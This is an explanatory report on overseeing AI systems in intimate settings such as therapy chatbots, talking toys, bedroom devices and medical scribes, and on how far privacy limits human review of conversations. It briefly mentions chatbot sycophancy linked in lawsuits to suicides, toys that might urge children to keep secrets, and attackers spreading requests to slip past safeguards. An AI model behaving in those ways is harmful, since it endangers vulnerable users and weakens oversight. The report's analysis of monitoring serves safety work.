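# Overseeing AI Where Human Monitoring Would Violate Privacy

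## Where these systems work and how AI is usually overseen

Overseeing an AI system means finding out how it behaves once people use it and correcting it when it does harm. For chatbots and voice assistants, the provider, which is the company that runs the system or supplies its model, does most of this work. Oversight depends heavily on content, meaning the words, sound or images that pass between a user and the AI, as opposed to counts, labels or summaries drawn from them. The provider stores content, software searches it for signs of trouble, and employees or contractors review part of it.

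That method is poorly suited to intimate settings, which are places or relationships where observation by an outsider is itself a harm. People now use AI in such settings, including bedrooms, therapy sessions and children's rooms. A chatbot can give dangerous advice there, as it can anywhere else, but the usual way to discover this is for a stranger to read the conversation.

### Four cases

People write or speak to a therapy or coaching chatbot about their troubles. It may be a product sold for that purpose or a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It receives whatever the user types or says, any files the user uploads, and often a stored memory of earlier sessions. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 41 percent of adults who had used AI for health advice had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. The main danger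 is a reply that worsens the user's condition because the system misses a sign of suicidal intent or agrees with a user whose thinking has gone wrong. Researchers call the tendency to agree sycophancy, and Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, points to lawsuits that blame it in part for several suicides among users of an earlier ChatGPT model. The user is usually alone but describes husbands, mothers and bosses in detail, and those people never agreed to appear in a company's records.

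A talking toy is a doll or stuffed animal with a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a language model, a kind of AI that generates text. The microphone picks up the child and any siblings, friends and parents within earshot, and some designs could add a camera. Such a toy could explain to a four-year-old how to light a match, or encourage the child to keep secrets from parents. Young children often can't recognise a bad answer as an adult might, and they may not be able to retell the conversation afterwards. The parent chose the toy, but the child may not have, and a visiting friend had no say in the choice.

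In a bedroom, the device may be a smart speaker or a household robot. A smart speaker normally waits for a wake word such as "Hey Google", so its microphone must always be on. Google warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that its Gemini assistant may start up after an accidental touch or a noise that resembles the phrase. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes devices that take in more, including home cameras that distinguish people from pets, summarise events and detect crying, and speakers that keep voice logs and draw on past requests. Such a device could send a recording to the wrong person or help one resident spy on another. A robot also moves, so its mistakes can injure people.

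Partners and overnight guests share the room with a device that someone else set up. Domestic workers are in an even weaker position because the device's owner is also their employer. For one study, He and colleagues interviewed 18 nannies, cleaners and other domestic workers in the UK and found that they had little power to negotiate over devices in employers' homes. A worker's profile could remain in the system after the job ended. The researchers recruited only people who regularly met AI devices at work, so the interviews cannot show how common these problems are. They do show that the account holder, who controls the settings, is often not the person being recorded.

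An AI scribe records a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Overhearing LLM Agents*, call such systems overhearing agents because they process a conversation between people without taking part in it. They note that pauses, hesitations and tone can indicate confusion, and that background noise gives clues to the setting. Most of the earlier audio systems in their survey turn speech into text and pass it to a language model, so a mistake can enter at either stage. A wrong dose or a missing allergy in the note could mislead any clinician who later relies on it. The patient may have agreed to the recording, though it is not easy to refuse one's doctor, and perhaps nobody asked the relative or interpreter who came along. A start button limits what the scribe takes in, but Zhu and Callison-Burch point out that a system that waits for a request may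 still need a rolling buffer of recent audio to make sense of that request.

### How many people use them

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. One in ten use them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share is one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). KFF found that 16 percent of adults had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year, but its question also covered people who looked up symptoms. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns as one would with a companion, which is closer to what a therapy chatbot does, 9 percent said they had done so, a share close to Pew's. Using chatbots for any health purpose is much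 more common, at 34 percent of adults in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026).

Young people often don't tell anyone that they turn to chatbots when upset. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey in which 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier. Of those users, 63 percent had told nobody. A parent or clinician who doesn't know about the conversations can't notice that they are going badly, so the provider may be the only one who can.

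Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) reports that 35 percent of U.S. adults have a smart speaker and 13 percent have a robot vacuum that uses AI. These home devices may be in any room, so at most 35 percent of adults have a smart speaker in a bedroom. Pew's list does not include toys.

According to the American Medical Association (2026), 81 percent of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023. In January and February, 1,692 physicians answered the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. The 81 percent covers every use of AI, not just scribes, though Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* lists documenting care among the most common uses.

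### From log to correction

Ordinary oversight starts with a log, a stored record of what the user sent and what the system answered. Keeping content after the system has answered is called retention. Some problems show only across many exchanges, so a provider that checked each exchange as it happened and then discarded it would miss them. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company adds that sophisticated misuse can be spread over several sessions and accounts. Since June 2026 Anthropic has therefore kept 30 days of logs for its most capable models, even for most business customers who had arranged for it to keep none (it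 offers some of them a form of monitoring without retention). Gradual harm to a user is hard to detect for the same reason. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern over a long conversation is worrying.

How long a consumer product keeps a conversation depends on what happens to that conversation. The retention periods below come from Google's notice, an OpenAI help page, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* All three companies make exceptions, such as for legal reasons.

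| Provider | Material | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Temporary chats | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Google | Saved chats | 18 months unless the user changes the setting |
| Google | Temporary chats, or chats with saving off | 72 hours |
| Google | Chats that a human reviewer has read | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them |
| Anthropic | Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
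| Anthropic | Chats flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic | Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

At Google and Anthropic, then, a conversation that has attracted attention can stay on file well after the user has deleted it.

The next step is flagging, in which software picks out conversations that may need attention. OpenAI uses several kinds of software for this. Classifiers score how likely a message is to belong to a category, such as threats of violence. Blocklists hold forbidden items, and hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Users can also report problems, as OpenAI explains in *Transparency & content moderation*. The automated checks don't require a person to see any content.

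All such software makes two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless conversation, and a missed case is a harmful one it fails to flag. Lowering the score at which a classifier flags a conversation reduces missed cases but adds false alarms. Because real danger is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags even when the software is good. Suppose 100 conversations in a million involve serious danger, and the software flags 90 of those and 1 percent of the rest. It will raise 10,089 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred will be correct. Anyone who checks them all will read 9,999 harmless private conversations to find 90 dangerous ones.

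At OpenAI, trained staff review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. The company says they do this because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. A novelist and a man planning an attack, for example, may type similar sentences. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for deeper investigation, or find a breach of the rules, which may lead to a ban. If the investigation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. This process requires a person to see users' content, usually including more than the message that was flagged.

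Reviewing flagged conversations cannot reveal the dangerous ones that the software missed. To estimate how many there are, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. In the example above, about 990,000 conversations are unflagged and ten of those are dangerous, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 on average to find each one.

Providers also have people read ordinary conversations to improve the product. Google's reviewers see a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Cox, working from leaked documents and real prompts, describes hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, sometimes seeing the whole conversation. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and one person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor reading their chats.

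The reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details before they read a conversation. But Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that reviewers can see a summary of the user's stored memories, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI acknowledges that its filtering model can miss uncommon identifiers. In a therapy conversation, the story itself may well identify the user, and a filter that removed it would leave the reviewer little to judge.

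The last step is to change the system. Engineers can adjust the flagging software, or use the reviewers' ratings and rewritten answers to train the model further. The contractors in Cox's account were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, which is the kind of safety correction a therapy chatbot needs. The engineers may never open a conversation themselves, but they rely on the judgements of people who did. They then need new conversations to learn whether the change worked.

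Users can opt out of some human review. Turning off the relevant setting keeps future Gemini chats from reviewers who work on improving Google's services, but Google still uses chats, with human help, to protect users and the public. OpenAI likewise lets users opt out of review for model improvement, though authorised staff and contractors may still read content to investigate abuse, give support or handle legal matters. Both companies advise users not to enter confidential or sensitive information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Someone discussing an abusive marriage can hardly follow that advice. Only the account holder controls these settings, so a nanny or a visiting child cannot opt out.

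### Why encryption leaves the provider able to read

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Encryption in transit protects a message as it travels between the user's device and the provider's servers, for instance from whoever runs the wifi in a café. Encryption at rest protects the stored copy, so a thief who steals the disk can't read it. In both cases the provider normally holds or controls the keys, so its reviewers can read the log.

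End-to-end encryption is stricter, because only the devices at the two ends of a conversation hold the keys, and the company that carries the messages cannot read them. This works for messaging apps because the company doesn't need to know what its users write to each other. A chatbot's model must have readable text to compute a reply, and it normally runs on the provider's servers, so the provider is itself one end of the conversation. That changes only if the model runs on the user's own device or inside hardware designed to keep its operator out. A toymaker can truthfully advertise that it encrypts everything a child says to a doll, even though the company that runs the model receives the words in readable form.

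## When being observed is itself the harm

A contractor who reads a stranger's therapy chat, tells nobody and forgets it by evening has leaked nothing. Many people would still mind. The case against routine human review in intimate settings starts from that reaction and has three premises:

1. Some activities lose their value, or people avoid them altogether, if an outsider watches.
2. The people who review AI logs are outsiders.
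3. Consent cannot cure this where the people observed are bystanders, children or patients in need.

If all three hold, routine review does harm even when every record stays secure. Review could still be right in some cases, but someone would have to weigh the harm done by reading each of the 9,999 harmless conversations in the earlier example against the benefit of finding the 90 dangerous ones.

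Observation differs from three other harms often discussed as privacy problems. Leakage is when content reaches someone who was never supposed to have it, such as a hacker. Misuse is when someone permitted to hold the content uses it for another purpose, such as advertising. Inference is working out something the person never disclosed. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models guessed sensitive attributes from innocuous text with up to 85 percent accuracy. A company can reduce leakage with encryption and misuse with strict rules for its staff. Neither prevents observation, because the observer is a reviewer the company has authorised to read the content.

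### Whether people act differently when overheard

The first premise is partly a claim about behaviour, which researchers can test. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (JAMA, 1997) reports a randomised trial in which 562 students at three suburban California high schools listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. One group heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, another heard a conditional promise, and a third heard no mention of confidentiality. In an anonymous questionnaire afterwards, 46.5 percent of the students who heard either promise said they were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drugs or mental health, compared with 39 percent of those who heard none.

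The effect on seeking care was larger. Of the students who heard no promise, 53 percent were willing to see the doctor again, compared with 62 percent after the conditional promise and 72 percent after the complete one. The students heard a taped doctor and reported only what they would do, so the gaps in a real clinic could be larger or smaller. But a provider that may read flagged conversations can honestly offer only the conditional promise, which the trial suggests puts some people off, though fewer than saying nothing does.

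People also hold back from a machine if they think a person is operating it. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, recruited 239 adults for a health interview with an animated character on a screen. They told some participants, chosen at random, that a computer ran the character, and told the rest that a person in another room was watching and controlling it. Regardless of what participants were told, a person controlled the character in some sessions and software did in others. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and less effort to make a good impression. Who actually controlled the character made no difference to either. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, including those who had not believed the description, so the remaining groups may have differed in ways that random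 assignment would have prevented.

Interviews with chatbot users fit this result. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the exchange felt private and free of judgement. One woman in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it wasn't a person. But 13 of that study's 21 participants named unwanted sharing of their chats with employers, insurers or others as a main concern.

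*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared chatbot accounts and interviewed 36 such users. The sharers changed their behaviour because they knew that others on the account could open their conversations. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so they cannot say how common this is. They also noticed a problem familiar from oversight in general. To check whether someone was obeying an unwritten rule against opening other people's chats, a user might have to open those chats.

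Kwesi and colleagues surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month about what would reassure them. Each participant imagined four new chatbots, each with a different privacy control, and rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot. Participants gave the highest ratings to controls for deleting a conversation or a whole account. They gave the lowest to running the AI on the user's own device, which can keep content from the provider entirely. Its odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for deleting a conversation. Some participants didn't know what running the AI on their device meant, and one thought it was a way to continue a conversation on another device. About one in six thought that no control would really protect them. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a strong safeguard does little to make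 users more open if they don't understand it.

An obvious objection to the first premise is that many people already go to chatbots for emotional support, although the companies disclose that staff may read conversations. If observation spoiled the activity, these people would presumably stop. The interviews suggest that many continue because they feel that nobody is there. But if the harm depends only on whether people believe they are being observed, as in the experiment by Gratch and colleagues, a provider could avoid the whole problem by reviewing chats quietly.

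So the behavioural evidence supports the premise only for observers whom people know about or suspect. The case that unnoticed observation is also a harm needs a different reason, and *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people have an interest in how others see and interpret them. An unknown reader forms an impression that the user had no chance to shape. Anyone who finds this unconvincing has reason to accept the premise only for known observers. A large review programme rarely stays secret for long, though, and its discovery affects even users who were never reviewed.

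### Who counts as an outsider

Reviewers might object that they are no more outsiders than the supervisor who discusses a trainee therapist's cases or the auditor who samples hospital records. They work for the service, promise confidentiality, and help make it safer. We can judge this comparison using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of what makes someone an outsider. Her theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from.

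As Register and colleagues explain, those norms depend on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the rule under which it is shared. Changing any of these can break the norm. Suppose a patient tells her doctor about a miscarriage. The doctor may tell a specialist who is treating her, because medical norms allow it. If the doctor told the patient's employer, which those norms don't allow, it would violate her privacy even if the employer did nothing with the information. On this theory, a fact can be private even though several people properly know it.

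A clinical supervisor fits the norms of therapy fairly well. The supervisor has professional duties to the client and is trying to improve that client's treatment, and the client can usually find out about the supervision. By the same norms, a contractor who rates ChatGPT's replies is an outsider. The contractor owes the user no such duties and is improving a product for other people, and the user probably doesn't know that the contractor exists.

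Reading a conversation is easier to justify when the reviewer opens it because someone's life is at risk. Confidentiality in human therapy already has an exception for clients who pose a serious danger. The second premise is therefore weaker for reviewers who respond to emergencies than for those who improve the product or read random samples. Even so, most of the conversations an emergency reviewer reads may be false alarms.

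Contextual integrity is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because the theory draws its norms from established settings, and a conversation with ChatGPT isn't one. A provider could say that the norms are those of software, where companies routinely inspect logs, while a user talking about a divorce may assume something closer to the norms of therapy. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a departure from existing norms can also be justified, depending on how it affects the purposes of the setting, such as a patient's wellbeing, and wider interests. Some human review could pass that test, but the provider would need to show that it helps the people in that setting, not just that it improves the product.

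### Where consent stops working

Consent is the usual way to make an outsider's presence acceptable, as when patients let medical students watch their operations. An adult who understands what reviewers do, agrees to it, and could have refused without losing the service has little reason to complain. The third premise concerns people who don't meet all of these conditions.

Bystanders are the clearest case, because usually nobody asks their permission. Even when a device's owner tells visitors and workers about it, they may not feel able to object or leave. Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues (2025), in *They Didn’t Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids*, interviewed 25 nannies and 16 parents who employed nannies in the United States. Nannies often hesitated to ask about cameras, while parents assumed that nannies didn't care. Most of the nannies were comfortable with smart speakers, which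 employers could not easily use to watch them, so they were not objecting to technology in general. Domestic workers in He and colleagues' UK interviews faced a further obstacle, because the agencies that placed them used vague contracts and tended to side with employers in disputes.

It is generally sensible for parents to consent on their children's behalf, but their permission means little if they don't know who will read the transcripts. It also covers only their own children, not a visiting friend.

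Consent is weakest as a justification for human review when the user is a patient. Doctors accept consent from sick and frightened people every day, and surgery would be impossible if they didn't. But a surgical patient consents to something meant to help them. A suicidal person who must accept human review to talk to a chatbot has to choose between being observed and getting no help, and the review may mainly benefit future users. Register and colleagues also describe privacy fatigue, in which people who feel overwhelmed by managing their privacy stop trying and disclose more. A provider could deal with much of this by offering the same help to people who refuse review, and consent can work for patients under those terms.

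### Whether a machine's reading counts

If software did the reading instead of people, perhaps nobody would be observing at all. Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, took this position about government surveillance in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005). He wrote that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. He thought that sifting by computer protected people, since it kept intelligence officers from reading most of the data.

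*Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (Müller, 2009) replied with a dilemma. If the machine understands the private information it analyses, that is itself a breach. If it doesn't, a person has to complete the analysis, and the breach happens then. The second part of the dilemma is out of date. In 2009, pattern-matching software produced so many false matches that its results were useless without a human investigator, but a provider today can have software read a conversation, judge it and suspend the account with no person involved. Even in 2009, the second part applied only to people whose data a human went on to inspect, so it did not refute Posner's claim for anyone else.

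Better models have made it more pressing to ask whether an AI itself counts as an observer. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which a system merely acquires information, from strong access, in which a subject perceives or understands it. On one view, a system that grasps the meaning of what it reads has strong access, and they thought AI might reach this point relatively soon. On another view, strong access requires conscious experience, which they considered less likely but possible. They don't settle the matter. If AI has only weak access and the provider keeps everyone else out, a chatbot, unlike a human therapist, could offer what they call "accessless" therapy, in which no one observes the client.

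In a commentary on surveillance by the National Security Agency, the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, argued that surveillance should be judged by how far it has consequences for people in the real world. It rejected the approach of judging it by how intelligent the reader is or whether the reader is human.

If a bedroom speaker records everything a couple says, but nobody plays the recording and no software analyses it, then nobody has observed the couple on any of these views. If they know about the recording, they may still lower their voices because someone might play it later. Their loss then comes from the possibility of being observed. If they don't know, they bear only a risk of future harm.

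Suppose a classifier reads every conversation on a therapy service, scores each one for suicidal intent, and discards the scores. Posner would see no invasion here, and by the ACLU's measure nothing has happened to anyone. If understanding is enough for strong access, a capable classifier might count as an observer. But it is hard to say what the user has lost, since the chatbot has already processed the same words at the user's invitation. The classifier is also useless for oversight until it reports something, if only a count. Users cannot tell a silent classifier from one that reports, so whether they speak freely will depend on whether they trust the provider's description.

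A classifier that can call the police, however, is an observer for the purposes of the first premise. One participant in the study by Kwesi and colleagues feared that being too honest about mental health could bring police to the house. Someone with that fear has reason to choose their words carefully, even if the software has no mind and never reports them. The same is true if the classifier runs on the user's own phone, as in client-side scanning. Such a classifier may still be justified, as a therapist's warning can be. Register and colleagues point out that an AI therapist will break confidences needlessly if it is too sensitive and fail to warn people in danger if it is not sensitive enough.

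The consequences a machine reader can trigger therefore matter more for oversight than whether it understands what it reads. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a plan in which fully automated systems would detect safety problems and pass only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. If the plan worked as described, human reviewers would read far fewer people's conversations, but a system that could report users would still monitor what they said.

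### What stored records have led to

The usual kind of review needs a stored record, which can outlast the purpose the company made it for. In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employees and contractors in several countries were listening to Alexa recordings, transcribing and labeling them to improve the product. Two workers in Romania heard what they believed was a sexual assault and said Amazon told them it was not the company's job to interfere, so the person they overheard got no help.

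Roomba's maker, iRobot, collected video from the homes of paid testers and employees who had agreed to this in writing, but they could not consent for everyone else who walked past the robot. In 2022 MIT Technology Review obtained images from these test vacuums, including one of a woman on a toilet. Workers in Venezuela hired to label objects in the images had posted some of them in online groups. Ordinary observation led to the leak because anyone allowed to view an image could also copy it.

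The AI toy maker Bondu built a web portal so that parents could check their children's conversations and staff could monitor the product. In January 2026 Wired reported that two security researchers had logged in with an ordinary Google account and found that they could see more than 50,000 chat transcripts, covering nearly every conversation the toys had held, along with children's names and birth dates. Bondu took the portal down within minutes of hearing from them and said it had found no evidence that anyone else had got in.

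Courts can also require companies to preserve or disclose stored conversations. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. For the several months that the order applied to new chats, it disabled deletion, the control that Kwesi and colleagues' participants valued most. According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and later a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, hoping to find users getting around its paywall.

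OpenAI was a party to the case and had its own reasons to resist. It offered to search the sample of 20 million chats and hand over only the relevant ones, but the Times refused. The court ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI planned to remove identifying details first. The Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants could then read the chats but not publish them. Most of the people who wrote the chats had no connection with the dispute.

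Character.AI lets users hold long role-playing conversations with invented characters. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that the company stored every exchange on its servers. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought buyers for its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data. The Justice Department's bankruptcy official, 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

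The states had also set nine conditions for handling user data. The draft contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The version that the eventual buyer signed in November depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent from users, and its privacy promises would end when the sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the plan. They said the company had promised users never to sell their data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The archive then for sale included the chats of 2.1 million minors.

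On 2 December the company named a winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it valued the bid at over $32 million and said the service would continue under the new owner. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts. Users' data is to move with the service, but the company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of people under 18. That exception can protect only users the company knows are under 18, and a 15-year-old who signed up with a false birth date may be treated as an adult.

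The sale still needed the court's approval, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an investment fund owns the buyer and formed it only in November. Deleting the archive could also have done harm, because families who are suing Character.AI over suicide and self-harm may need the chats to prove what the characters said. But a court could preserve those families' records without sending millions of other people's conversations to a company that did not exist when they wrote them.

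## What an oversight guarantee is and how much evidence it takes

A provider that stopped reading intimate conversations would still need to know whether its system was hurting anyone. Oversight involves five jobs, and only some of them require a person to see the conversations.

### Five jobs of oversight

The most urgent job of oversight is stopping a harm in progress. If a user tells a therapy chatbot that he has just taken an overdose, help has to reach him within minutes. Software can show him a crisis line or pause the conversation without storing what he wrote.

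Measuring how often a harm occurs takes longer. It requires a definition of the harm and a count, but not anyone's name or story. For instance, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Human readers are most needed for discovering harms that nobody foresaw, because engineers can't easily build a classifier for a problem they haven't thought of. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians who read conversations at Grow Therapy, a US mental health company, noticed that its AI coach tended to side with clients in their quarrels.

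Verifying which system is running matters because companies change their models. A toymaker could test a talking doll with one model and later switch to a cheaper one, and the test results would no longer apply to the dolls children use. Checking for such a switch requires evidence about the software but not about what children say.

The remaining job is holding someone accountable after a harm, which means establishing what happened and who must repair the harm or pay for it. This often requires the content of a specific conversation, but the injured user or their family may be able to provide it.

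A method can do one of these jobs well and be useless for another. A monitor, meaning software that checks a system's inputs and outputs for signs of harm, might show the crisis line to hundreds of people in danger without the provider knowing how many others it missed. A monthly random sample could give a good estimate of how many were missed, but too late to help the people in the sample.

### The parts of a guarantee

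An oversight guarantee is a stated claim about a system's behaviour, together with the evidence for it, its error rate, the delay before anyone learns of a failure, and the parties whom people must trust for it to hold. Here is an invented example for a therapy chatbot:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a user describes a plan for suicide, the chatbot shows a crisis line at least 95 percent of the time |
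| Evidence | Clinicians played the user in 1,000 scripted conversations, and the chatbot showed the line in 970 |
| Error rate | The chatbot failed in 3 percent of tests, so the true rate for conversations like these could be a little over 4 percent |
| Delay | The clinicians repeat the tests every month, so a new fault could last a month before anyone notices |
| Trusted parties | The clinicians, to write realistic scripts, and the provider, to give users the same model it gave the clinicians |

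Nobody read a real user's conversation to produce this guarantee. Its weak points are also easy to find. A critic could ask whether suicidal people write the way the scripts do, or how often the chatbot shows the crisis line to people who don't need it.

Delay should be listed separately because it can make an accurate system useless. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns the review of AI agents that do AI research, divides delay into the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. If a monitor flags a suicidal message within seconds on Friday night and a reviewer opens it on Monday, the guarantee may be good enough for measuring harm, but not for preventing a suicide over the weekend.

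Companies often offer something weaker than a guarantee. A promise is a claim about future conduct without evidence, such as a toymaker's assurance that it will never sell recordings of children. A privacy policy states what a company allows itself to do with data, which has little bearing on whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice. An access rule limits who may open a conversation, as when Grow Therapy allows only designated quality staff and the client's own therapist to do so. Such a rule can protect users from unwanted readers, but it is not evidence that the staff obey it or that the coach is safe. A provider could turn the rule into a guarantee by having an outside auditor check the record of who opened which conversations, and by publishing how many breaches the auditor could have missed.

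### What a clean sample can rule out

The most familiar evidence comes from reading a random sample. Suppose reviewers read *n* conversations and find no harm. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance that any one conversation is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that could plausibly have produced a clean sample, set this chance to 5 percent:

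(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After a clean sample of *n* cases, the upper 95 percent bound on the rate is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

So if 3,000 conversations contain no harmful ones, the harm rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service with 350,000 conversations, roughly as many as Grow Therapy's coach had held, would have about 350 harmful ones.

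Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a side effect has not appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, where the bound can be much weaker. If 150 of the 3,000 conversations came from teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 1 in 50.

Detecting rare harms requires very large samples. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 conversations will contain no harmful ones about 74 percent of the time, even though 35 people across the service may have been harmed. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 30,000 conversations, almost 9 percent of the total, and find no harm in any of them. If they found even one harmful conversation, the upper bound on the rate would rise to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the sample size. A provider that adds random noise to its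 published counts to protect privacy needs a still larger sample.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harm they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If reviewers miss 30 percent of harms, the bound becomes 3 divided by 0.7*n*. The same 3,000 clean conversations then allow a rate as high as 1 in 700, or 500 harmful conversations in 350,000.

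The result also depends on what reviewers count. OpenAI's estimated rate of signs of psychosis or mania is seven times higher per weekly user than per message. A review of thousands of separate conversations might miss that a chatbot is slowly drawing someone away from their friends. The evidence covers only the version that reviewers sampled, so a cautious provider would start counting again from zero after a major update.

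### Why volunteers may not represent everyone else

A provider could answer many of the objections to human review by sampling only people who agree to it, but the rule of three would then apply only to those people. *Missing data as data* illustrates the problem with the example of burglary. If 99 percent of a city's residents report that they haven't been burgled, burglary is probably rare there, but if only 10 percent report this and the rest stay silent, it is much harder to tell whether burglary is rare.

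Suppose that volunteers account for 10 percent of the 350,000 conversations, and that reviewers read 3,000 of theirs and find no harm. The volunteers' 35,000 conversations could still include up to 35 harmful ones. The sample alone sets no limit on the number of harmful conversations among the other 315,000. Even if people refused review for only 1 percent of conversations, 3,500 would be closed to reviewers, which is ten times the number of harmful conversations that the rule allows in the whole service.

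The 3,500 were surely not all harmful, but people who refuse probably differ from people who agree in ways that matter. Someone who is planning suicide and fears a visit from the police has a strong reason to refuse, and so does someone whose husband might find out what she wrote. Volunteers may also write more guardedly once they know a stranger could read their words, so the sample might not show how even they normally use the chatbot.

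Software can partly check whether volunteers resemble refusers. If a monitor flags the same share of conversations in both groups, they are probably similar in the harms that the monitor can detect. The comparison doesn't show whether they are similar in other harms, including the unforeseen ones that human readers were supposed to discover.

### What rarity does to alerts

A random sample can show how common a harm is, but it misses most of the people affected. A monitor can check every conversation but raises many false alarms, and a somewhat better monitor does not help much. The first section of this report illustrated this problem with a monitor that caught 90 percent of dangerous conversations.

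Take a harm that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and a monitor that catches 95 percent of harms and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million conversations, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 106 is correct. If people read every alert, and each conversation comes from a different user, they will observe about 10,000 users to find the 95 whose alerts are correct. In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI compares the same problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

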